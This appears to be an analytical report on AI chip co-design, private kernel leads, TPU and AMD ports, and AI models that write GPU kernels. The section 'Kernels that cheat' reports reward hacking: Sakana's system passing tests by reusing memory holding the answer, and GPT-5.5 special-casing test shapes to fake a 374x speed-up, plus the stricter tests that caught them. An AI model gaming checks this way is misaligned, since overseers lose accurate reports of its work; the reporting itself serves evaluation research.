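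This limits attention, as Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. Each attention head works with lists of numbers of a fixed length, the head size. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a head size of 128, half the width of the grid, so its attention multiplications can reach at most 50% utilisation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a head size of 64, which limits its attention multiplications to 25%. Neither model loses much on NVIDIA's GPUs, because their tensor cores work on smaller tiles.

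A lab that can influence the model, the kernels and the chip can avoid this waste by choosing them together. This is called co-design, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers test how different head sizes, expert widths and other shapes affect the model's quality.
2. Kernel engineers work out how fast each shape would run on the lab's chips.
3. The lab picks the shapes that give the best quality for the money, and the engineers write kernels for those shapes only.
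4. Chip designers use the lab's plans to decide how much memory, bandwidth and arithmetic the next chip needs, and the researchers then adapt the next model to that chip.

Google's TPU 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as the previous generation, so that it can hold the KV caches of models that reason at length.

Co-design makes a kernel less useful to anyone who copies it. A Pallas kernel for a head size of 256 would not run on a rival's NVIDIA GPUs, and would be the wrong shape for a model with a head size of 64. The rival could still learn which steps to fuse or how to arrange the data, but would have to write new code.

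Published models can favour one chip in the same way. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview (*Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*) that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Hopper, the H100's generation, and that TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly. He thinks this explains much of what people call the CUDA moat. Most of the best open models have shapes that suit NVIDIA's chips, so companies that use these models buy those chips, even if they never write any CUDA.

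### Patel's hundredfold gain

Patel also argues that designing the model, software and chip together can achieve far more than improving each separately. Doubling the efficiency of each would be expected to give an eightfold gain, but he says a lab that optimises all three together could get a 100-fold gain.

The roofline formula shows why the combined gain can exceed the product of the separate ones. Suppose a kernel needs one millisecond for its arithmetic and one millisecond to move its data, and does both at once. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed would not help, because moving the data would still take a millisecond. A model that moved half as much data would not help on the old chip either, because the arithmetic would still take a millisecond. With both changes, the kernel takes half a millisecond, so its speed doubles. But that is still only a twofold gain, so this effect can't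 turn three real twofold improvements into a 100-fold gain.

Patel's best figure is a roughly 30-fold improvement from Hopper to Blackwell in the most optimised setups for DeepSeek's models. Blackwell's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only about 2.5 times Hopper's, so most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as 4-bit numbers, larger racks and better software. This supports his view that chip speed alone matters less than people think. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of fitting a model to the chip, because if he means V3 or its close relative R1, DeepSeek had not designed the model for Blackwell.

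The slowdown when a model fits the chip badly gives another estimate. A head size of 64 makes attention's matrix multiplications up to four times slower than a size that fills the TPU's grid. If they would otherwise take 20% of the running time, the whole job takes up to 1.6 times as long. Engineers can sometimes recover part of this loss. Ibarra and colleagues describe a new cache layout that wasted less space on padding, doubled the usable cache and raised throughput by 16.5% in one test.

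A model can also run cost-effectively on a chip it wasn't designed for. Patel counts Alibaba's models among those designed for GPUs, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.5 produced up to 50% more tokens per dollar on the Ironwood TPU than on NVIDIA's B200. The TPU's throughput was only 5% higher, so most of the gain came from its lower cost. Both chips used 8-bit numbers in this test, and NVIDIA's chips stayed ahead when they could use 4-bit numbers.

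Published figures therefore suggest that a good fit can improve some operations by a factor of up to four, and a whole model by less. Patel's example needs an extra factor of about 12. Labs may have achieved larger gains privately, but he gives no measurements that separate the effect of co-design from everything else.

### What outsiders can tell about private leads

Outsiders usually cannot measure how far ahead a lab's secret software puts it. To do so, they would have to run two labs' software with the same model on the same chip, which the labs don't allow. They can look at utilisation, serving speeds and profit margins, but all of these depend on more than software.

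Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who can write custom TPU kernels. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that Anthropic could train at 40% utilisation on Google's Ironwood TPU, compared with 30% for a typical user of NVIDIA's GB300. At those rates, the same amount of useful training would cost Anthropic 52% less on TPUs than on GB300s. It would still cost about 36% less if utilisation were 30% on both chips, because TPUs are cheaper to rent.

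The implied software lead is 40/30, or 1.33×, and even that is probably too high. Patel and colleagues point out that NVIDIA advertises peak speeds its chips can't sustain, which lowers their utilisation however good the software is. The 40% is also an assumption about what Anthropic could achieve, since it has not published a figure.

Such a lead would still be worth a lot. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour for each of the 600,000 TPUs it agreed to rent from Google, or about $8.4 billion a year. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, Anthropic would need a third more chips to do the same work, which would cost another $2.8 billion a year.

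Serving speeds are easy to measure, but a lab with a fast service may have better kernels or may just be running smaller batches. Patel gives an example in which the same hardware could produce 10 tokens per second for each of 100 users, or 250 per second for a single user. The single user would get answers 25 times as fast, but each token would cost four times as much.

Profit margins are no clearer as evidence of better kernels. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it spent on computing, but that may be because customers were willing to pay more for its models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it cut the price by about 67%. Better kernels could have made this possible, but so could cheaper chips or a smaller model.

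Analysts can't even be sure which chips a lab uses for which work. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) thought that Google Cloud, with its TPUs, ran most of Anthropic's services. In his later interview, Patel said that Anthropic trained mostly on TPUs and served customers largely from Amazon's chips and GPUs. Anthropic may have moved the work, or one account may be wrong.

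The best evidence of a long lag comes from Google, which had run prefill and decode on separate groups of TPUs for years before it began preparing the method for outside users in mid-2026. In September, customers still had no fully optimised version, and Ibarra and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GB300 racks gave about 30% better value at medium response times. But Google's lead over its rivals was much shorter, since DeepSeek and NVIDIA both had software for separating the two stages by March 2025.

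### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Anthropic uses NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and it plans to add AMD's. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium, that its influence was growing, and that Trainium was becoming almost a custom chip for the company.

Trainium2 has much weaker specifications than NVIDIA's GB200. It can do 667 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, compared with the GB200's 2,500, and has a memory bandwidth of 2.9 terabytes per second, compared with 8. The gap is smaller in bandwidth, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Trainium2 is highly competitive on bandwidth per dollar. This suits Anthropic's heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores. Writing the answers is decode work, which is mostly limited by memory bandwidth.

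However, Amazon, not Anthropic, owns Trainium, which Teece would call the complementary asset. According to ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026), Amazon is now willing to sell Trainium to other companies' data centres. Those buyers would also benefit from any features Anthropic requested, but they would not get Anthropic's kernels.

Using several kinds of chip also lets Anthropic buy more computing power during a shortage, run each job on the chip that handles it most cheaply, and bargain better with suppliers. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its NVIDIA chips before it had used any TPUs, because NVIDIA wanted to keep OpenAI as a customer. They think NVIDIA gave the discount by investing in OpenAI rather than cutting its prices.

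The main drawback of using several kinds of chip is the extra engineering. In maderix's example of 240 combinations of model, chip, number format and batch size, each kind of chip accounts for 60. Engineers have to write kernels for each kind of chip and check that the model gives equally good answers on all of them.

Anthropic had trouble with this in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

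- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some answers. According to the unofficial summary *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English text.
- A bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks.

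The compiler bug existed before August. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and exposed the bug when it removed the workaround while improving the code. Because the three faults caused different symptoms on different chips, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic declared the problem resolved on 17 September, according to its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

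Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. He works for a competitor that mainly uses its own chips, but the concern is reasonable. A lab with one kind of chip can fit its models closely to that chip and has only one set of kernels to test, while a lab with three must compromise on model shapes or accept that some chips will run its models less well. The compromise may be small if the lab chooses shapes that fill the TPU's grid, since GPUs handle a wide range of shapes efficiently.

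### How secrets get out

A lab's employees can take their knowledge to a competitor without taking any files. Anthropic's former Google engineers already knew how TPUs and XLA worked, which probably saved Anthropic a lot of time. Google lost some of its exclusive expertise but gained a customer that could use its chips well.

Suppliers learn about their customers too. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and sells finished racks of them directly to Anthropic. Patel and colleagues expected Anthropic to give Google valuable advice on its future hardware and software. Google also competes with Anthropic, and it could learn a lot from this advice about what Anthropic's models need, even if it never sees Anthropic's kernels.

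Labs publish some of their methods in papers and open-source code. Rivals can also reproduce a secret result, especially once they know it is possible. Patel says OpenAI's GPT-4o used only some of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and was slightly smaller than V3. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without describing its design. If Patel is right, DeepSeek had a similar model seven months later and published the details.

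### The Linwei Ding case

Stealing documents is a direct way to get a rival's secrets. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. To avoid detection, he copied the contents into a notes app on his work laptop and saved them as PDFs. The files described the TPU's instruction set, the software that manages TPUs, and the system that assigns work to thousands of chips.

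During this time, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded another company in Shanghai. He sent colleagues there a document with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Google discovered the earlier uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after they began.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the seven trade-secret convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), but described the theft in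 his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

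A start-up without TPUs could do little with the stolen details of their instruction set, but it could learn more from the design of a system that keeps thousands of chips busy, because much of that would also apply to other chips. Ding's company would still have needed the chips, the money to buy them and engineers who could turn the documents into working software.

### Why OpenAI and Google made some software public

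OpenAI released Triton, its kernel language, as open source in 2021, but it could still keep its own kernels private. PyTorch's compiler now generates Triton code for GPUs, so developers at many companies have a reason to find bugs and improve the language. OpenAI can also hire people who already know Triton. Triton works on AMD's GPUs as well as NVIDIA's, so OpenAI has less code to rewrite if it buys from AMD. Competitors get the same tool, but OpenAI sells access to its models and doesn't need to be the only company with a good kernel language.

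Google wants to sell more TPUs, and Oracle's cloud will offer them from 2027. Most AI developers use PyTorch, but TPU software developed around JAX, Google's own framework. The first TPU version of vLLM used PyTorch/XLA, software that connects PyTorch to the XLA compiler. Its replacement translated PyTorch models into JAX, which caused many problems. Google's new software, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch use TPUs directly. According to Google's *TorchTPU*, the goal is for developers to be able to switch a PyTorch script to TPUs by changing only its initialisation. Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026, and LMSYS (2026) announced that SGLang would also get a version based on it.

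Better public software makes TPUs more attractive to customers, including some that compete with Google's own AI lab. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. But Google earns money on every TPU it sells or rents. Patel and colleagues estimated that renting 600,000 TPUs to Anthropic would bring in $42 billion. By comparison, a lead in serving software that customers can't use is worth little to Google's cloud business.

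TorchTPU makes models easier to run on TPUs, but doesn't necessarily make them run fast. It still relies on XLA and Pallas kernels. Ibarra and colleagues say that engineers can optimise a model in weeks if its shapes suit the TPU's grid, but that a model with awkward shapes needs new kernels before it can match its performance on GPUs.

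## Kernels written by AI models

Anthropic and Google need new kernels for every new chip and model shape, and few people can write good ones. AI models now do part of this work. If they become good enough at it, rivals could copy an improvement in days instead of months, but the leader could also find its next improvement sooner.

### How a model writes a kernel

Kernels suit AI models because a computer can check both whether a kernel works and how fast it runs. Most systems use a loop like this:

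1. A program gives the model some working code, usually in PyTorch, and asks for a faster kernel.
2. A testing program, or harness, compiles the kernel and reports any errors.
3. The harness runs the old code and the new kernel on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree, apart from small rounding differences.
4. It times both versions over several runs.
5. The model reads the results and revises the kernel, and the system keeps the fastest correct version.

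Anne Ouyang, Simon Guo and colleagues introduced KernelBench in 2025 to measure how well AI models write GPU kernels. It has 250 problems in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations that a kernel can fuse, and 50 whole networks. The score is the kernel's speed relative to PyTorch's. In the standard test, the model receives no results and cannot revise its work.

The full loop makes a large difference. *AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On KernelBench's chains of operations, only 22% of the model's first attempts were correct. Du and colleagues then had it practise on 200 invented tasks and turned its most frequent mistakes into 78 short rules. The most common mistake, made 138 times, was using the name of a number format as if it were a function. With the rules in its instructions, the model got 54% right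 at the first attempt.

After 50 rounds of revision, the system had a correct kernel for every problem, and the kernels ran at 2.63 times PyTorch's speed on average. The average rose to 3.11× after 100 rounds and 3.27× after 200. In one example, the first kernel ran at 0.70× PyTorch's speed, and the model reached 3.73× in 22 steps. Two large rewrites produced most of that gain, raising the speed from 0.85× to 1.91× and later from 2.42× to 3.61×, and small edits added the rest.

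### Kernels that cheat

A model in such a loop learns to pass the test, and sometimes the easiest way is to skip the computation. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels skipped the computation. The system had found a flaw in the test harness that let a kernel pass by reusing memory that still held the correct answer. One tester found a kernel to be three times slower than the original. Sakana admitted the mistake, and its researchers later published a stricter benchmark.

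Newer models cheat too. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had to write a kernel for ReLU, the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so a correct kernel would leave them unchanged. GPT-5.5's kernel simply returned any input that had the same shape as the test's, for a measured speed-up of 374×. It ran a proper ReLU kernel for any other shape, so a test with different shapes would not have caught it.

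Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford therefore kept the shapes of the inputs but changed their values, multiplying them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They rejected any kernel that failed on one of these versions. The negative inputs caught most of the cheats.

They also corrected an unfair comparison that involved no cheating. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary circuits. One line of code lets it use the tensor cores with a slightly less precise format called TF32, which can be up to eight times as fast. A model could get a high score just by calling NVIDIA's cuBLAS library in this mode, although any PyTorch user could get the same speedup by adding that line.

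Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on H200 chips in May 2026. Each model made five separate attempts at every problem, and the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules. Their average fell to 0.88 times with the TF32 setting and the new tests, but this was still the best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.80 times and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.60 times.

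The comparison with TF32 lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup more than the tests for cheating did. On chains of operations, the TF32 comparison cut the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the new tests then lowered it to 0.85×. Cheating had a larger effect on single operations, where the new tests cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17× and the TF32 comparison then lowered it to 0.90×.

An average of 0.88× understates how useful the models are, because a company could keep PyTorch's kernels wherever the models' kernels are slower. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. The models also did better with 16-bit numbers, which most AI developers use and which PyTorch already runs on the tensor cores. With these, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on chains of operations.

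Even so, the 1.63× speedup is not a lead over rivals, because Zhang and colleagues measured it against PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs each operation separately. PyTorch's free compiler can fuse many of these operations automatically, so a competitor could get part of the same gain without AI-written kernels. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch, which could force a company to serve fewer users at once.

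### Against expert kernels

Du and colleagues also tested AdaExplore on a B200 against the expert-written kernels from cuBLAS and FlashInfer that companies use to serve models.

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to the expert kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 7.22× | 1.75× |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.42× | 0.42× |
| Attention during decode | 18.17× | 0.15× |

A kernel can be much faster than PyTorch's and still be much slower than an expert's. The model's attention kernel was 18 times as fast as PyTorch's version, but the expert kernel was about 118 times as fast. The model's kernel went through all the earlier tokens twice for each attention head. The expert kernel used online softmax to go through them once, and it also used 8-bit numbers and special Blackwell instructions.

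Normalisation is much simpler than matrix multiplication and is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. The model's best kernel loaded each row of 2,048 numbers once and did everything else in registers. Matrix multiplication needs much more careful scheduling, and NVIDIA's engineers have worked on it for many years. Du and colleagues used a small model and only 50 steps for these tests, so a stronger model with more time would probably do better on the harder operations.

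A larger effort has since produced attention kernels that are faster than FlashAttention. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) describes KernelSeek, a system built at Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University. Between June and August 2026, Claude and other coding tools, guided by humans, wrote one attention kernel for the H200 and another for the B200. The kernels cover only the forward pass, so they can be used to run models but not, on their own, to train them.

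The table gives average speeds relative to FlashAttention and to the fastest alternative for each case. The alternatives were FlashAttention, FlashInfer and NVIDIA's cuDNN.

| Chip and cases | Over FlashAttention | Over the fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| H200, all 182 cases | 1.16× (version 3) | 1.10× |
| H200, 10 production cases | 1.10× (version 3) | 1.08× |
| B200, all 124 comparable cases | 1.46× (version 4) | 1.07× |
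| B200, 8 production cases | 1.10× (version 4) | 1.02× |

KernelSeek matched or beat FlashAttention in 135 of the 182 cases on the H200 and 98 of the 124 on the B200. It matched or beat the fastest alternative in only 63 of the 124 B200 cases. That alternative was usually cuDNN, which was faster than KernelSeek on ordinary prefill and large-batch decode. Some of KernelSeek's largest speedups over FlashAttention came on very short jobs, where starting the kernel took up much of FlashAttention's time. A company that already picked the best existing kernel for each job would therefore gain much less than 1.46×, and only about 2% on the production cases.

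Oliaro and colleagues released both kernels as open source, so Snowflake did not keep even this small lead. The more important result may be how little human labour the kernels took. The people involved wrote no kernel code and sent 162 messages in the 16 recorded sessions, whereas expert teams have typically needed months to write an attention kernel for each new generation of chips.

### What people still contributed

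Human guidance made a large difference. Before KernelSeek, Oliaro and colleagues had built an agent that worked alone, using a profiler, technical documentation and a store of lessons from earlier attempts. It used Claude Opus 4.8, ran for about 62 hours and cost $660. Nearly all its kernels were correct, but the best ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. The agent made no real progress in the last 98 of its 133 steps because it kept editing the same basic design.

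On the same 26 cases, KernelSeek reached 1.13×. In one session, a person asked, "What configs are bringing down the geomean?" The agent then found that it was using a very slow backup kernel for three head sizes. Fixing this raised the average from 0.44× to 0.96× in four hours. Later, the agent concluded that its kernel had reached its limit, but after another question it found that an unnecessary step outside the kernel was taking up some of the time.

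The comparison is not a clean test of human guidance, because Oliaro and colleagues ran each system only once and KernelSeek had already spent two days building a kernel for a related set of tests. They have since written 101 general questions for an agent to ask itself, but have not yet tested whether these questions can replace a person. If the questions can, the scarce skill of knowing where to look for wasted time would also become easy to copy.

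### Why the studies give such different results

Much of the difference between 0.88× and 3.11× comes from what each study measured. Zhang and colleagues gave much stronger models five attempts without feedback, while Du and colleagues let a weaker model revise its work 100 times. Du and colleagues also tested on the A6000, an older chip, and only on the two harder levels of KernelBench.

The two groups also seem to have averaged speed-ups differently. Zhang and colleagues used the geometric mean, in which a kernel that is four times as fast and one that is four times as slow average to 1×. The ordinary average of those two speed-ups, 4 and 0.25, is about 2.1×. Du and colleagues appear to have capped every speed-up at 10× and taken an ordinary average, which gives more weight to a few large speed-ups.

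KernelSeek's 1.07× is a more impressive result than AdaExplore's 3.11×, because it was measured against the best attention kernels available. Companies have released stronger models since these experiments. KernelSeek's last two recorded sessions used Claude Opus 5, while the other studies used only earlier models.

### Anthropic's test with training code

Anthropic tests new models by giving them a program that trains an AI system and asking them to make the program run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× on this test in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

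The improvement from 3× to 52× in about a year is strong evidence that the models have become better at optimisation, but it does not show that Anthropic's real training runs sped up as much. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the test program started below 2% utilisation or the model found a way to do less work. Engineers have already removed most of the easy waste from code that runs on thousands of expensive chips. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one of Google's kernels, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

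The human figure of 4× describes one working day, and a specialist with several weeks would presumably get well beyond it. But a company with good models can now do many such days of work at once. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That is long enough for many rounds of testing and revision.

### Claude's port to AMD chips

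Anthropic has also used Claude to move its own software to a new kind of chip. At AMD's event in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said the company had expected this to be a big project. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, one engineer set Claude to work on a rack supplied by AMD and left it running over the weekend. By Monday, one of Anthropic's leading models was running on AMD's MI355X, and a chart showed that the model's speed had kept rising for two days. Shan and colleagues say Brown himself set Claude to work, using a command called "/goal".

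Anthropic gave investors a more precise account in November, as it prepared to go public. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took about three days to get prefill for one internal model to a usable speed on the MI355X. Claude wrote or adapted nearly 100% of the kernels, with little human help. Anthropic said the work would take 6 to 12 months by traditional methods.

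This is probably the same project that Brown described, since the chip and the length of time match, though neither account says so. The November version is narrower. 李 describes a complete adaptation to AMD's platform, but a footnote in Anthropic's presentation limits the result to prefill for a single model. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) gives the same scope. That scope excludes training, decode and much of the other work needed to run a service. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth and on how the software handles KV caches, so it would need more than good prefill kernels.

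Anthropic's comparison of three days with 6 to 12 months may exaggerate the time saved. That is 60 to 120 times shorter, but 快科技 describes 6 to 12 months as the usual time for dozens of engineers to add a whole new chip platform. If so, Anthropic compared the time for part of that job with the time for all of it. Anthropic was also trying to impress investors, and it did not publish how close the kernels came to the chip's peak speed.

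Claude's kernels could still save Anthropic money without being the best in the world, as long as they make reasonably good use of a cheaper chip. At Ye's estimated chip prices, an MI355X needs only 36% of a B300's speed to produce cheaper tokens.

The port also had a practical use. AMD said in July that Anthropic was already using MI355X chips. 快科技 reports that the first gigawatt of the MI455X chips Anthropic has ordered will start to arrive in the first half of 2027. The MI455X has a different instruction set, so Claude will have to rewrite or adapt many of the kernels, which will better test how quickly it can do a full port.

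AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude over several years to speed up AMD's software development. Any improvements AMD adds to ROCm will also reach its other customers, including OpenAI and Meta, but Anthropic can keep the kernels for its own engine private.

Infinity, a start-up, reported that its AI system took even less time, ten hours, to rebuild CUDA-like software for hardware from d-Matrix, a company that makes chips for running AI models. A working first version falls far short of CUDA's tested libraries, but it could make the chip usable much sooner. That matters most to a small chip maker, which cannot afford the hundreds of engineers it would otherwise need.

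### Do agents make CUDA less important?

If these results hold up more widely, they weaken one of the main reasons to stay with NVIDIA. Companies have traditionally had to pay engineers for months to rewrite and tune their software before they could use another maker's chips. 李 quotes the analyst Austin Lyons as saying that the era of the CUDA moat is over, but 快科技 argues that one limited port cannot settle the question.

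The kernel studies support Xu Bing's view that testing AI-written code is now the bottleneck. KernelSeek's H200 kernel at one point passed all 40 of its tests, but when Oliaro and colleagues added the full range of cases that the serving engine vLLM needs, 6 of 58 failed, and some outputs were wrong by a factor of several hundred. In another session, an AI judge wrongly accepted that the agent had met its goal, and a person had to overrule it. Such errors can be hard to find in a live service, as Anthropic found in 2025 when faults on different chips made Claude's answers worse for weeks.

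CUDA's mature testing tools remain an advantage because AI-written kernels are difficult to check. But a customer can build a good set of tests once and reuse it for every later kernel, and AI models can help write the tests. Even if checking stays difficult, it may not protect NVIDIA for long, especially when the customer is a large lab that already runs its models on several kinds of chip.

Chris Lattner of Modular thinks the effect of AI is exaggerated, because optimising code is harder than writing it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98% of the problems but beat PyTorch's speed on only about half, which fits his view. KernelSeek's results fit it less well, because its agents also optimised the code, although they needed guidance from a person.

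AMD's results suggest that AI agents had not closed its performance gap with NVIDIA by the summer of 2026. AMD's engineers were already using agents, yet in August the MI355X had less than a twentieth of NVIDIA's performance in one test of long sessions with Qwen3.5. Shan and colleagues think agents should eventually help AMD more than NVIDIA, because AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source and agents can read and change them. So far, the best evidence that switching between chips is easy comes from Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models and its own serving engine, while most companies have neither.

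Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, raises another objection, that cheaper software does not make it cheap to match the best companies. If agents cut the cost of a given kernel by 90%, the leaders can spend the savings on many more attempts at a better one. A rival would then pay less to reach last year's standard but may still be as far behind the leaders as before.

NVIDIA is using agents to optimise kernels. Its AVO system spent seven days working on attention kernels for the B200. According to Oliaro and colleagues, it explored more than 500 ideas, kept 40 versions and produced code up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. NVIDIA has also worked on agent-based optimisation with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

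Under the formula lead = g^L, the lead stays the same if agents speed up improving and copying equally. Suppose a leader doubles the speed of its software every year (g = 2) and rivals copy each improvement after six months (L = 0.5). The lead is 2^0.5, or 1.41×. If agents make both improving and copying twice as fast, g becomes 4 and L becomes three months, so the lead is still 4^0.25 = 1.41×. The lead shrinks only if copying speeds up more than improving does. If the lag fell to a month and a half while g stayed at 4, the lead would be about 1.19×.

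AI agents probably help more with copying fast kernels than with setting new speed records. An agent trying to match a public kernel has a speed to aim for and a program to check its answers against, while an agent trying to beat every existing kernel has no target that is known to be achievable. Secret kernels are harder to copy, but learning how fast a rival's kernel runs could still help, because engineers could then see if their own agent had stopped too early.

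### The strongest model and the most test chips

A lab can use a new model to improve its own software for months before selling access to the model. During this time, its agents may find optimisations that rivals' agents cannot. If the private model let the lab triple its software's speed each year, and rivals got an equally good model three months later, the lead would be about 1.32×. The lab would have to keep producing better models to maintain this lead.

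Developers can get better kernels from the same model by guiding it and giving it more attempts. GPT-5-mini, a small model, initially got 22% of answers correct on KernelBench's chains of operations. With rules, feedback and 100 attempts, it achieved a threefold speed-up. KernelSeek did far better than an unguided agent that used one of the same models. A rival with a slightly weaker model might therefore keep up by running it for longer or prompting it better.

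Running agents for longer takes chips, but optimising a single kernel doesn't take many. Oliaro and colleagues used one server with eight H200s and another with eight B200s. At $3 an hour for each GPU, renting both for the whole 51 days would have cost about $59,000. A start-up or a university could afford that, so a lab can't expect to keep a lead in individual kernels just by owning more GPUs.

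Software that runs across many machines is much more expensive to test. According to Shan and colleagues, an engineer working on it used to need about two servers, but now each of the engineer's agents needs GPUs too. With 24 agents, each using two eight-GPU servers, one engineer would occupy 384 GPUs. The 2,000 chips that AMD added for its developers in July 2026 would supply only five such engineers. Shan and colleagues think AMD's teams have enough GPUs for work on single servers but far too few for larger systems. Simulators could reduce the need for real hardware, but engineers would still have to check the final version on real machines.

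NVIDIA and the largest labs are best placed to use AI models to write kernels. Anthropic and Google have strong models and huge numbers of chips, but they also need those chips to train models and serve customers. Anthropic pays more than a billion dollars a month for computing, so even a 1% improvement could pay for thousands of hours of testing. A small company could use the same agents to find the same 1% improvement, but it would save far less money.

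The advantage of a private model could be largest just after a new chip arrives, when public software is still poor. For example, FlashAttention-3 came out about two years after NVIDIA published the H100's specifications. A lab whose agents could write a similar kernel within weeks would have run attention about twice as fast as companies still using FlashAttention-2. NVIDIA could shorten such a lead by having agents write kernels for a new chip before customers receive it and shipping them in cuDNN.
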